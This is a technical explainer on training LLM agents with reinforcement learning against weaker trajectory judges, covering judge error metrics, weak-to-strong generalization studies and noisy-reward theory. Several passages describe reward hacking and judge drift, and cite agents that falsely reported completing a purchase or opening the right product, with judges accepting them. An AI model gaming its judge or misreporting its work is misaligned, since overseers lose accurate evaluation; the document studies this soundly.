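# Reinforcement learning of stronger agents against weaker trajectory judges

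## What is a trajectory judge, and in what sense can it be weaker?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it attempt tasks and then making high-reward attempts more likely. Agents are language models that act in many steps through a browser, a code repository or other tools. Their reward often comes from a second language model, the trajectory judge, which reads the record of an attempt (the trajectory) and decides whether the agent did what the user asked. The agent may already be better at the task than its judge, or become better during training.

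Suppose a user wants a table for four on Friday at seven. The agent opens a booking site, finds the restaurant, picks the date, sees that seven is full, takes the 7:30 slot and reports that it has booked the table. The trajectory contains the instruction, every click and keystroke, the page that followed each one, and the final message. The judge receives the log and some of the screenshots and returns yes or no, which is converted to a reward of 1 or 0.

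Even this small case needs some judgement, because the judge must decide whether 7:30 is close enough to seven. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma et al., 2026) defines success as what a reasonable user would consider done. It assumes that a user who wants a table is flexible about which platform the agent books it on, but that no user would accept a purchase they didn't request.

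### The training loop

The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, identify as the dominant family for agents that learn by interacting. The agent first attempts the same task several times, and because it samples its actions at random, the attempts differ. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenWebRL*, who train an agent on live websites, use five attempts per task. The judge then gives each attempt i a reward R_i, and the algorithm converts the rewards into advantages:

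A_i = (R_i − mean) / std

The mean and standard deviation are calculated over the group. If the judge accepts two attempts out of five, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so each accepted attempt gets an advantage of +1.22 and each rejected one gets −0.82. The update raises the probability of everything the agent wrote in the accepted trajectories and lowers it for everything the agent wrote in the rejected ones. A cap limits how far one update can move the model.

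Every action in a trajectory gets the same advantage. If the agent is rewarded for a booking that took ten clicks, three of them pointless, training reinforces all ten. Hu and colleagues estimate that typical trajectories for graphical interfaces run 50 to 200 steps, with a single reward at the end. The agent can learn from that reward which steps mattered only because pointless clicks also appear in rejected attempts, so their effects roughly cancel over many groups.

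The advantage also depends only on how an attempt's verdict compares with the others in its group. If the judge accepts all five attempts, or none, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. Yang and colleagues discard these groups and keep sampling until they have 48 groups with mixed verdicts.

The formula has no term for whether the restaurant is holding a table. If one of the two accepted attempts booked Saturday instead of Friday, it gets +1.22 like the other, and the agent becomes a little more likely to book Saturday.

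Real systems add some mechanical checks around the judge. Yang and colleagues give a reward of −1 when an attempt ends in repeated formatting errors, and they do not consult the judge if the agent never finished. *Weblica* (2026), which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as judge and four attempts per task, discards attempts that the judge labels as failures caused by a broken website. *ZeroGUI* (2025) runs a 32-billion-parameter judge on all the screenshots several times and rewards the attempt only if the judge rates it a success every time.

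### Why use a judge at all

Some bookings can be checked without a judge. In one task from *Skill Self-Play* (2026), the agent books a table with a single structured command, so a program can check the restaurant's identifier, the date, the time and the number of guests. Checking a booking on a live website is harder because the trainer can't access the database that stores it, the pages change from week to week, and each new task would need its own hand-written rule.

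Hand-written rules also make mistakes. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared expert labels for 1,302 web trajectories with the results of the original benchmarks' official rules. The rules passed only 55.9% of the trajectories that the experts judged successful. For example, one task asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The rule required the exact string "Acadia National Park", so it failed an agent that answered in a full sentence.

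Model judges are more likely than the rules to accept failed attempts. Of the attempts that the best of the twelve judges accepted, 69.8% were real successes, compared with 83.8% for the rules. In one case, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent stopped after putting it in the cart, but the judge's written explanation described a completed purchase.

### How to measure a judge

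A judge that answers yes or no can be right or wrong with either answer. The table shows these four outcomes for one judge, using error rates that Rosset and colleagues measured against human labels, scaled to 100 successful and 100 failed trajectories.

| | Agent succeeded | Agent failed |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 76 | 45 |
| Judge rejects | 24 | 55 |

The true acceptance rate (TPR) is the share of successful trajectories that the judge accepts, here 0.76. The false acceptance rate (FPR) is the share of failed trajectories that it accepts, here 0.45. Their difference is the Youden index, J = TPR − FPR, here 0.31. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) uses J to summarize how informative a reward is to an agent. J is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one that accepts failures as often as successes, and negative for one that accepts failures more often.

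J combines a judge's two error rates into one number, so judges that make very different errors can have similar values of J. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, reports a language-model judge of maths answers that accepts 33.6% of wrong answers and rejects 16.2% of right ones, for a J of 0.50. It also reports a trained reward model that accepts only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejects 39.2% of right ones, for a J of 0.59. These values don't rank the two, because they were tested on different problems, but the two would teach an agent quite different things.

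Studies often report two other measures. The first is the area under the curve (AUC). Many judges produce a graded score, which the trainer can turn into a verdict by choosing a threshold. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ordering. Unlike J, which describes the judge at one threshold, AUC does not depend on the threshold.

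The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between verdict and truth. Writing TP and FP for the numbers of true and false acceptances, and TN and FN for the numbers of true and false rejections:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN))

The judge in the table has an MCC of 0.32, close to its J value. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, prefer MCC to plain accuracy because it uses all four cells and is less distorted when successes far outnumber failures. The imbalance still affects it, though. If the agent improved until 90% of its attempts succeeded, and the judge's TPR and FPR stayed the same, the MCC would drop to 0.21. A falling MCC during training can therefore have a harmless cause, so it helps to see TPR and FPR as well.

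### Five things "weaker" can mean

People call a judge weaker than an agent when the judge has fewer parameters, is worse at doing the task (acting competence), is worse at telling good attempts from bad ones (judging competence), has less time to reason, or receives less evidence. These often go together, but not always.

Size is the easiest measure of a judge's strength to report and probably the least informative. Yang and colleagues trained a judge with 8 billion parameters that agreed with GPT-4.1's verdicts on 89.8% of 500 held-out trajectories, more often than a general-purpose model four times as large. GPT-4.1 had also supplied the small judge's training labels, which gave that judge an advantage on this test. In *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026), which concerns models that control robots and vehicles, the largest off-the-shelf judge accepted the fewest failures but also rejected 31% of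 the real successes.

A model that is better at a task is also not necessarily better at judging it. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) measured both abilities in two small judges that graded the same agent's solutions to school maths problems. The judge with 0.6 billion parameters solved 58.5% of the problems itself and had an AUC of 0.702 when grading, while the one with 1.5 billion solved 60.5% and had an AUC of 0.677. Both differences are tiny (the gap in solving is four problems out of 200), so this case only illustrates that the two rankings can differ.

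Many people expect judging to be generally easier than acting, as noticing the wrong date on a reservation is easier than making the reservation. *Hard2Verify* (2025) offers some support. Three models wrote solutions to hard maths problems and then checked their own steps, and each model checked a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. However, a model that called every step correct would score the same on checking as on writing, so only the margin above its writing score shows skill at checking. The models were also checking their own work rather than a stronger model's.

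A judge's competence depends heavily on which agent's work it reads. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 judges with 15 solvers. A Qwen2.5 judge with 72 billion parameters rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions written by a weak 8-billion-parameter model (an FPR of 0.32), but only 17% of those written by a much stronger one (an FPR of 0.83). Strong solvers' mistakes are harder to catch because they make a mistake early and then reason consistently from it, while weak solvers contradict themselves. A frozen judge, one that isn't updated during training, can therefore get worse merely because the agent has changed.

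Experiments that use a "judge" vary widely in how much reasoning time they give it. Wang's judges write no reasoning. Their reward depends on how much more probable "Yes" is than "No" as the model's next word. Yang and colleagues' judge writes an explanation before its verdict. Kenton and colleagues sample their judge eight times and average the votes.

A judge can be a more capable model than the agent and still have less evidence of what happened. The judge used by Yang and colleagues gets the instruction, the action log, the final answer and three screenshots from an attempt that can run to 30 steps. That can be enough to catch an error. When one task asked for the closest five-star dentist to zip code 98011, the agent returned a dentist 0.2 miles away, and the judge rejected the attempt because the screenshots showed that the search was centred on another town, Quincy. Without screenshots,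 a judge can miss this kind of error. Lù and colleagues describe an agent that had to open the product in the second row and second column of a page. It opened one from the first row but wrote that it had opened the right one, and the judge accepted that description.

Rosset and colleagues provide the best comparison of model strength with the rest of a judge's design, because they ran two existing judging procedures with a stronger model. The first, from the WebVoyager benchmark, gives the judge screenshots and the final answer. The second, WebJudge, from *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), has the model list the task's key requirements (for a restaurant search, say, the location and the rating), selects the most relevant screenshots and adds the action log. Rosset and colleagues' own Universal Verifier writes a scoring rubric for each task and looks for evidence on each criterion separately.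 The rates below come from 140 trajectories with human labels.

| Procedure | Model | TPR | FPR | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.67 |

The stronger model made both older procedures stricter, and it made WebJudge so strict that its J fell. With the same model, J ranges from 0.36 to 0.67 across the three procedures. The sample is small and all the trajectories come from one agent, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but the choice of model clearly does not determine judging competence by itself. Because the training loop receives only verdicts from a judge, judging competence is the sense of "weaker" that affects the agent directly, and the other four senses matter through their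 effect on judging competence.

### Surpassing, plateauing and drifting as measurable claims

Training against a weaker judge could end with the agent surpassing the judge, levelling off, or drifting toward work that the judge wrongly accepts. To tell these outcomes apart, an experimenter needs to plot both the judge's average verdict and the agent's true success over the course of training. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) calls these the verifier reward and the oracle reward. The experimenter also needs something to compare the true success with, and studies differ in what they use.

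An agent surpasses its judge if its true success rate after training is higher than the judge's own when the judge attempts the same tasks with the same tools. Measuring this requires running the judge as an agent. Kenton and colleagues did this for maths problems, and their judge solved 66.7% of the validation set. Their agent started slightly below that. If it had started ahead of the judge, staying ahead after training would have shown nothing. This comparison differs from the one in research on weak-to-strong generalization, where the strong model learns from a weaker model's answers rather than its verdicts.

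Egashira and colleagues define a plateau as an agent's true success rising and then levelling off below that of the same starting model trained with a verifiable reward, meaning a mechanical check such as a reference answer. In the experiment of Kenton and colleagues, the run with verifiable rewards peaked at 77.3%, so an agent that levelled off at 70% would have plateaued even though it surpassed its judge's 66.7%. Levelling off at 66.7% would be a narrower finding, and the one people usually mean when they worry that a judge acts as a ceiling.

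An agent drifts, or hacks the judge, if the judge accepts more and more of its work while its true success stays flat or falls. A fall is hard to misread, but flat success may only mean that training was too short or the model too small, so a claim of drift also requires a comparison run with verifiable rewards. In Wang's runs with correct answers as the reward, the agent with 1.5 billion parameters gained 5.4 points, so its failure to improve under the judges was due to the judges. The agent with 0.5 billion gained 2.2 points, with an interval that included zero, so we can infer little about the judge from that agent's flat success.

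One run can fit all three descriptions at different times. The agent may surpass its judge early, level off, and then get worse while the reward keeps rising. Which description applies depends on the checkpoint the experimenter reports, and Kenton and colleagues point out that someone without ground truth cannot identify the best checkpoint.

Ground truth for web tasks depends on human judgement. Two annotators in the study by Lù and colleagues agreed on success 89.3% of the time on a subset they both labelled. Rosset and colleagues later applied their own guidelines to 30 trajectories that those annotators had marked as successes, and counted 8 as failures. A claim that a web agent has surpassed its judge by a few points is therefore meaningful only if the same people, or the same rules, scored both.

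## What does weak-to-strong generalization lead us to expect?

The best-known evidence that a strong model can outperform its weak supervisor comes from experiments with labels rather than verdicts. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI studied how people could supervise future AI systems more capable than themselves. They used a small language model to represent the people and a large one to represent the more capable system.

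### The original experiment

The researchers first fine-tuned the small model on correct answers to create the weak supervisor. The supervisor then labelled a fresh set of examples, with some mistakes, and the researchers fine-tuned the large model (the student) on those labels. They also fine-tuned a second copy of the large model on correct labels to measure how well it could do with perfect supervision, which they called the strong ceiling.

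They summarized each comparison as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (strong ceiling − supervisor)

All three terms are scores on the same test, measured against ground truth. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling 80% and the student 70%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor gets 0, and one that matches the ceiling gets 1.

The formula also works for a judge if the lower reference is the judge's own success rate at the task and the upper reference is the agent's success rate after training with a verifiable reward. In the maths experiment by Kenton and colleagues, an agent that reached 72% would have recovered half the gap between 66.7% and 77.3%, but that fraction means little without the agent's success rate before training.

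Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. The results depended heavily on the task.

| Task | What the label gives | PGR with plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | One of two classes | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | The best first move | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the gap was small |
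| Reward modelling | Which of two chatbot replies people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% |

Students beat their supervisors in nearly every pairing. Reward modelling is the closest of the three tasks to what a judge does, and it had the worst results.

Burns and colleagues' explanation is that the student already has most of the abilities it needs. A large pretrained model can already distinguish positive reviews from negative ones, so even noisy labels are enough to indicate which of its abilities the task requires. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) proved a version of this for small two-layer networks. Their student starts with a rough estimate of where the relevant feature lies, and the weak model's outputs let it locate the feature precisely, though the weak model's error limits the accuracy they can guarantee. If this explanation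 is right, there is less reason to expect similar gains when a student has to learn something new.

### Students also learn the supervisor's mistakes

The student is trained to reproduce the labels, including the wrong ones. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, a student that fitted the labels perfectly would have a PGR of zero.

The experiments showed signs of this. If a supervisor is right on 70% of examples, a student that answers everything correctly agrees with it on exactly 70%. On a two-class task, agreement can be higher only if the two share some mistakes, and it was often noticeably higher. When the gap between the models was large, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 15 percentage points of PGR on the language tasks and 5 on reward modelling, but finding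 that moment requires the correct labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. Its error bounds for classification depend on the quality of the weak model and on the training objective, and they give a reason not to train for too long.

Two other results were more encouraging. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to fit them. Changing the training objective to strengthen the student's confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the labels, raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and largest student. The change didn't help everywhere, and it sometimes hurt when the two models were close in size.

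Three years later, the older methods don't look especially strong on newer models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a model with half a billion parameters to label chat preferences for training a student model with 4 billion. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, the best of which recovered 0.23 of the performance gap between the weak teacher and the same student trained on correct labels. Nine Claude agents, left to invent their own methods, reached 0.97 in five days.

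The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so part of the 0.97 may come from searching against the test score, and tests on other data are more informative. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same study, gives a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding for the agents' best method, while their second-best made coding worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, the gain was half a point, within the noise. All of these tasks were still classification with fixed labels.

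### From labels to trajectories

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to agents. The weak model was Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on expert demonstrations, and the strong model was the 13-billion version. The agents worked in three simulated environments, which were an online store (WebShop), elementary science experiments (ScienceWorld) and household tasks (ALFWorld).

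The weak model attempted each training task several times, and the environment scored every attempt. Ye and colleagues then merged the attempts into a tree. Two attempts share a branch while they take the same actions in similar situations, and split at the first different action. If two shopping attempts run the same search but then open different products, and only one ends in the right purchase, the split shows which click mattered. This gives more precise information than one reward spread over a whole trajectory.

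They trained the strong model on the tree in two ways. The first, Tree DPO, takes pairs of continuations from the same split and makes the higher-scoring one in each pair more likely. The second uses Monte Carlo tree search to assemble one good path per task for the strong model to imitate. This search repeatedly explores the tree and favours branches with high average scores. The table gives average reward on a scale of 0 to 100.

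| Model and training | WebShop | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, expert demonstrations | 47.1 | 41.2 | 44.8 |
| 13B, expert demonstrations | 51.0 | 53.6 | 51.5 |
| 13B, Tree DPO on weak trajectories | 53.2 | 55.4 | 56.0 |
| 13B, tree search on weak trajectories | 56.9 | 58.2 | 57.5 |
| 13B, ceiling | 58.3 | 56.9 | 59.0 |

The ceiling is the 13B model after further training to prefer expert trajectories over its own. Tree search recovers 88% of the gap between the 7B model and this ceiling on WebShop, 108% on ScienceWorld and 89% on ALFWorld.

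These figures are high, but the gap between the models was small. The strong model has less than twice as many parameters as the weak one, and after the same expert training it led by only 3.9 points on WebShop, 6.7 on ALFWorld and 12.4 on ScienceWorld. A second pair, Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters, was 6.2 points apart on WebShop and 3.7 on ALFWorld. Ye and colleagues also tried a wider gap on WebShop, where the 7B Llama 2, which scored 47.1, supplied trajectories for Llama 3 8B, which scored 60.8. Tree search then raised the student to 63.7, compared with 65.3 when the trajectories came from the 13B model, so the weaker explorer still helped, but less.

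For the question of judges, the source of the scores matters more than the size of the gap. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, the weak model supplied the attempts and the environment decided which had succeeded. In training against a weak judge, the strong model makes the attempts and the weak model decides which succeeded. The results therefore show that a strong agent can learn from a weaker agent's experience when the scoring is sound, but they provide little evidence about what happens when the scoring is weak.

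### Where weak supervision falls short

A judge has to assess work unlike the examples its developers tested it on. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested how well reward models trained on weak labels perform on unfamiliar data. They trained each model on one dataset of human or AI preferences, then tested it on others of the same broad kind, such as different collections of helpful and unhelpful replies.

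In one case, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters labelled the HelpSteer3 dataset, and a Llama model with 8 billion learned from those labels. On held-out HelpSteer3 examples, the 8B model picked the preferred reply 75.7% of the time and the 1B model 74.0%. On another helpfulness dataset, from Anthropic, the 8B model was right only 54.4% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Most of this shortfall came from the change of dataset rather than the weak labels, since the same 8B model reached only 61.0% there when trained on HelpSteer3's correct labels, compared with 72.6% when trained on Anthropic's own data.

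The same pattern holds on average across model pairs and datasets. Students with plain weak-label training fell 1.01 points short of a model trained on correct labels when tested on the dataset they had learned from, and 6.37 points short when tested on another. Students trained on correct labels from the original dataset still fell 5.22 points short on the other one. So a good score on familiar examples is weak evidence that a reward model will stay accurate as an agent's work changes, and better labels alone would not keep it accurate.

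The study also shows that PGR can mislead when the teacher and ceiling scores are close. In one pairing, the teacher scored 71.05% and the ceiling was 71.31%, so a student that improved on its teacher by 2.75 points recovered more than ten times the gap. In such cases, only the raw scores are useful.

One popular remedy for bad labels is refinement, in which the strong model sees some of the weak model's answers and writes better ones, which then serve as training data. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, argue on theoretical grounds that refinement leaves an error that more data cannot remove.

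They treat the strong model as a mixture of hidden "concepts", which could be personas. Suppose a chatbot sometimes answers as a patient tutor and sometimes as a sarcastic one, and the aim is to get only the tutor. A weak model has the right persona but gets facts wrong. If the chatbot trains directly on the weak model's answers, it picks up the factual errors too. With refinement it writes its own answers and avoids most of those errors, but it has to infer the intended persona from flawed examples. The share of refined answers written in persona k is

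q̂(k) = Σ_j q(j) · P(k | j)

where q(j) is the share that persona j ought to have and P(k | j) is the probability that the model infers k from examples of j. If the model sometimes mistakes the tutor for the sarcastic persona, some sarcastic answers remain in the training data, however many examples it sees.

Somerstep and colleagues also describe an idealized procedure that does converge to the right behaviour. It takes the personas from the strong model and only their proportions from the weak one. Under their assumptions, then, the weak answers contain enough information, but the usual methods fail to extract it. These assumptions are strong, because they require the personas to be statistically distinguishable and alignment to change only how often each appears. Somerstep and colleagues doubt that the procedure would be practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. In a small test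 with GPT-4o-mini, direct training lowered accuracy and refinement transferred the persona only partly, while a simplified version of their procedure did well on both accuracy and persona transfer.

### Why a judge's verdicts are different

In Burns and colleagues' experiments, the supervisor labels the data before training starts, and the student learns to reproduce those labels. A trajectory judge instead grades whatever the agent produces at each stage of training. The agent is more likely to outperform its supervisor in this setup because it has no answers to copy. However, the repeated grading of new work also makes it more likely to drift toward outputs the judge overrates.

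Imitation pulls a student toward its supervisor even where the student is better. Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, show this for a method in which the student writes its own text and learns to match a teacher's probabilities for each next word. The usual measure of mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, which is zero only when two distributions are identical. If π is the student's distribution and π_T the teacher's, then

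argmin_π KL(π ‖ π_T) = π_T

The best possible student by this measure is a copy of the teacher. A reward includes no teacher policy π_T for the agent to match. It is at its maximum whenever the judge accepts everything the agent does, even if the judge could do none of it itself. A judge that cannot navigate a booking site may still be able to tell from the confirmation page whether a booking is correct, and an agent can learn to navigate the site from those verdicts. How far the agent can surpass the judge this way depends on whether judging is easier than acting.

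Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, compared imitation and reward using the same weak model. Their student had 7 billion parameters and scored 56.7% on the AIME 2024 maths competition. The teacher had 1.5 billion parameters and scored 51.3% after its own reinforcement learning. When the student imitated the teacher, its score fell to about 50%. The researchers then used the teacher differently. They compared it with its own earlier version and rewarded the student for words that the teacher's training had made more likely:

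reward = log π_T − log π_ref

where π_ref is the teacher before its reinforcement learning. With this reward the student rose to 63.1%. The comparison is good evidence that a weak model limits a student much less as a source of reward than as a model to copy. But the teacher had learned from verifiable rewards, so its changes reflected which answers were actually correct. A weak judge's verdicts come with no such guarantee.

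A weak supervisor can make more mistakes when it judges attempts during training than when it labels them beforehand. Suppose a supervisor overlooks bookings made for the wrong day, and 50 of 1,000 recorded attempts contain that mistake. If a student trains on fixed labels for these attempts, the number of wrong labels stays at 50 however long training lasts. If the same supervisor acts as a judge during reinforcement learning, each wrong-day booking it accepts makes the next one more likely. When 400 of 1,000 attempts are for the wrong day, the judge makes eight times as many mistakes, although it hasn't changed. Researchers call the general problem overoptimization. Judging during training does allow the judge to penalize a new kind of mistake as soon as the agent starts making it, but only if the judge detects it.

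The experiments with labels did not include this process. Burns and colleagues did not study the reinforcement learning step, and they listed as an open question whether a reward model trained on weak labels would remain reliable if another model optimized against it. Le and colleagues used their reward models to choose the best of four replies, which is a mild form of optimization against them, but did not train a model on the rewards.

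It is also doubtful whether the finding that larger students copy fewer mistakes applies to agents trained against judges. To copy a supervisor's mistakes, a student has to learn a rule that predicts them, which seems hard. An agent doesn't need such a rule at first, because it tries many things and training reinforces whatever the judge accepted. Greater ability may even make the problem worse, since strong solvers' mistakes are harder for a judge to catch.

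## How can a reward carry an agent past its judge?

An agent trained on verdicts doesn't copy its judge, so it can surpass the judge if behaviour that earns more acceptances also succeeds more often. Simple algebra shows that it does, as long as the judge is equally likely to reject any success and equally likely to accept any failure.

### Errors that slow learning without capping it

Let p be the agent's true success rate on a task. The judge accepts a share TPR of the successes and a share FPR of the failures, so the expected reward q is

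q = TPR · p + FPR · (1 − p) = FPR + J p

Expected reward is a straight line in p with slope J. Training follows the gradient of q, which is J times the gradient of p:

∇q = J ∇p

For any J above 0, a change to the agent that raises true success also raises expected reward, so the same policy maximizes both. The formula does not include the judge's own ability to do the task.

Suppose the judge has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.3, and the agent succeeds 40% of the time. Then J is 0.5 and q = 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. The standard deviation of the rewards is also 0.5, so in a large group an accepted attempt gets an advantage of +1 and a rejected one gets −1. The average advantage is 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6 for a real success and 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 for a failure.

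| | Perfect judge | TPR 0.8, FPR 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| Mean advantage of a success | +1.22 | +0.6 |
| Mean advantage of a failure | −0.82 | −0.4 |
| Gap between the two | 2.04 | 1.0 |

The judge is often wrong about individual attempts, but its errors average out over many attempts and leave a signal about half as strong as a perfect judge's. If the agent improves until it always succeeds, its reward rises from 0.5 to only 0.8, because the judge still rejects a fifth of its successful attempts. A reward curve that flattens at 0.8 can therefore result from the judge's errors rather than the agent's.

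The judge's error rates can vary between tasks, but J has to be positive on each one. J can be positive on average and still be zero or negative on some tasks. *Checking the Checkers* reports that a judge working without reference answers rejected 0.6% of the correct solutions to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of those to the hardest quarter. If that judge accepted more than 51% of the wrong solutions to the hard problems, its J on them would be negative, and training would make the agent worse at those problems, where it had the most to learn.

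### The threshold at J = 0

Rad and colleagues developed this idea into a theory of how training unfolds. They show that the gap in average advantage between successes and failures is J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. In the simplest version of their model, the agent's success rate then changes over time as

dp/dt = η (J/σ) [p(1 − p)]²

where η is the learning rate. If J is positive, p climbs toward 100%. If J is zero, p has no tendency to move either way, and if J is negative, p falls toward zero. Noise affects how fast the agent gets to its destination but not where it ends up, which they sum up as "rate, not fate". The squared factor makes learning fastest on tasks the agent gets right about half the time and very slow on tasks it almost always fails.

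They tested the theory by training a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters to write Python. Unit tests gave the correct verdicts, and the researchers flipped some at random to imitate judges with chosen error rates. Each run covered 10,239 problems twice, with eight attempts per problem and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on the first attempt. The table shows averages over five runs.

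| J | FPR | TPR | Held-out problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The direction of change matches the theory in every row. Training stopped after 1,410 updates, so it is unknown whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up with the clean one.

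The two judges with a J of 0.3 make opposite errors. The strict judge, which rejects some successes but never accepts a failure, did better than the lenient judge, which accepts some failures but never rejects a success. The J/σ formula may explain why. When the agent rarely succeeds, the strict judge accepts almost nothing, so σ is small (0.19 at the start of training, compared with 0.44 for the lenient judge) and each acceptance has a large effect on training. The strict judge's lead is smaller in practice because many groups of eight contain no accepted attempt, so the agent learns nothing from them. Late in training, the lenient judge should do better, because in theory the remaining failures shrink in proportion to 1/t² if the judge never rejects a success, but only to 1/t if it sometimes does.

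Many trainers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which changes the conclusion. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, proved that with a fixed penalty, random errors leave the agent at a strictly lower final success rate, however long it trains. In their idealized model, each round of training moves the success rate on a problem from p to

p_next = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p₀)/p₀) · exp(−J/(βσ)))

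where p₀ is the starting success rate, β is the strength of the penalty and σ is the standard deviation of the judged rewards at p. For the judge in the worked example and an agent that starts at 40%, a strong penalty of β = 1 holds the agent at 65%, while a perfect judge would take it to nearly 100%. With β = 0.1, both judges take it to nearly 100%. So a noisy judge can cap the agent's performance, but in this model the cap matters only when the penalty is strong compared with J.

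### How much random error training tolerates

Experiments with deliberately corrupted rewards differ on how much the noise harms training. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 57,000 maths problems. They flipped the verdict on every attempt at a random share of the problems. With 40% of problems flipped, the model climbed from about 5% to a peak of 72.0% on a standard test, compared with 75.9% without noise. At 50%, where J is zero, training failed.

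In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and varied both the number and pattern of errors in the verdicts. In some runs they flipped the verdicts for a whole group of attempts at once, and in others they flipped verdicts individually. The table compares these results with those of El Mansouri and colleagues, who flipped individual verdicts on maths problems.

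| Study | Model | Random errors | J | Noisy result | Clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | 40% of problems | 0.2 | 72.0 | 75.9 |
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | 30% of groups | 0.4 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | 10% of attempts | 0.8 | 86.4 | 90.0 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Qwen3 0.6B | FPR 0.3, TPR 0.6 | 0.3 | 62.2 | 74.3 |
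| El Mansouri and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | FPR 0.3, TPR 0.6 | 0.3 | 24.9 | 52.2 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | FPR 0.3, TPR 0.6 | 0.3 | 52.6 | 52.8 |

The scores are comparable only within a row, since the tests differ and some figures are peak scores while others are final scores. Even so, J clearly doesn't predict the size of the loss. Plesner and colleagues' model lost more when they flipped 10% of attempts individually than when they flipped 30% of whole groups, though the first figure rests on only two runs. Lv and colleagues expected the opposite, and flipped whole problems because they thought scattered errors would only slow training.

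Flipping every verdict in a group reverses the sign of each advantage in it. If this happens to 10% of groups, the average signal is 80% of the clean one. Flipping 10% of individual verdicts also reduces J to 0.8, but it changes σ as well. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, a perfect judge gives a gap of 3.33 between the advantages of successes and failures. Flipping 10% of groups reduces the average gap to 2.67, while flipping 10% of individual verdicts raises σ from 0.30 to 0.38 and reduces the gap to 2.08. At a success rate of 50%, both kinds of error would reduce the gap by the same amount.

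Some of the large losses in El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments probably come from their setup. They used a fixed number of passes through the data and a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but left out the usual cap on the size of an update. In a short test reported in *Checking the Checkers*, restoring the cap raised a noisy result by about 6 points. The outcome also depends on the model. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped 30% of the problems, although J was still 0.4, where the theory predicts only slower learning.

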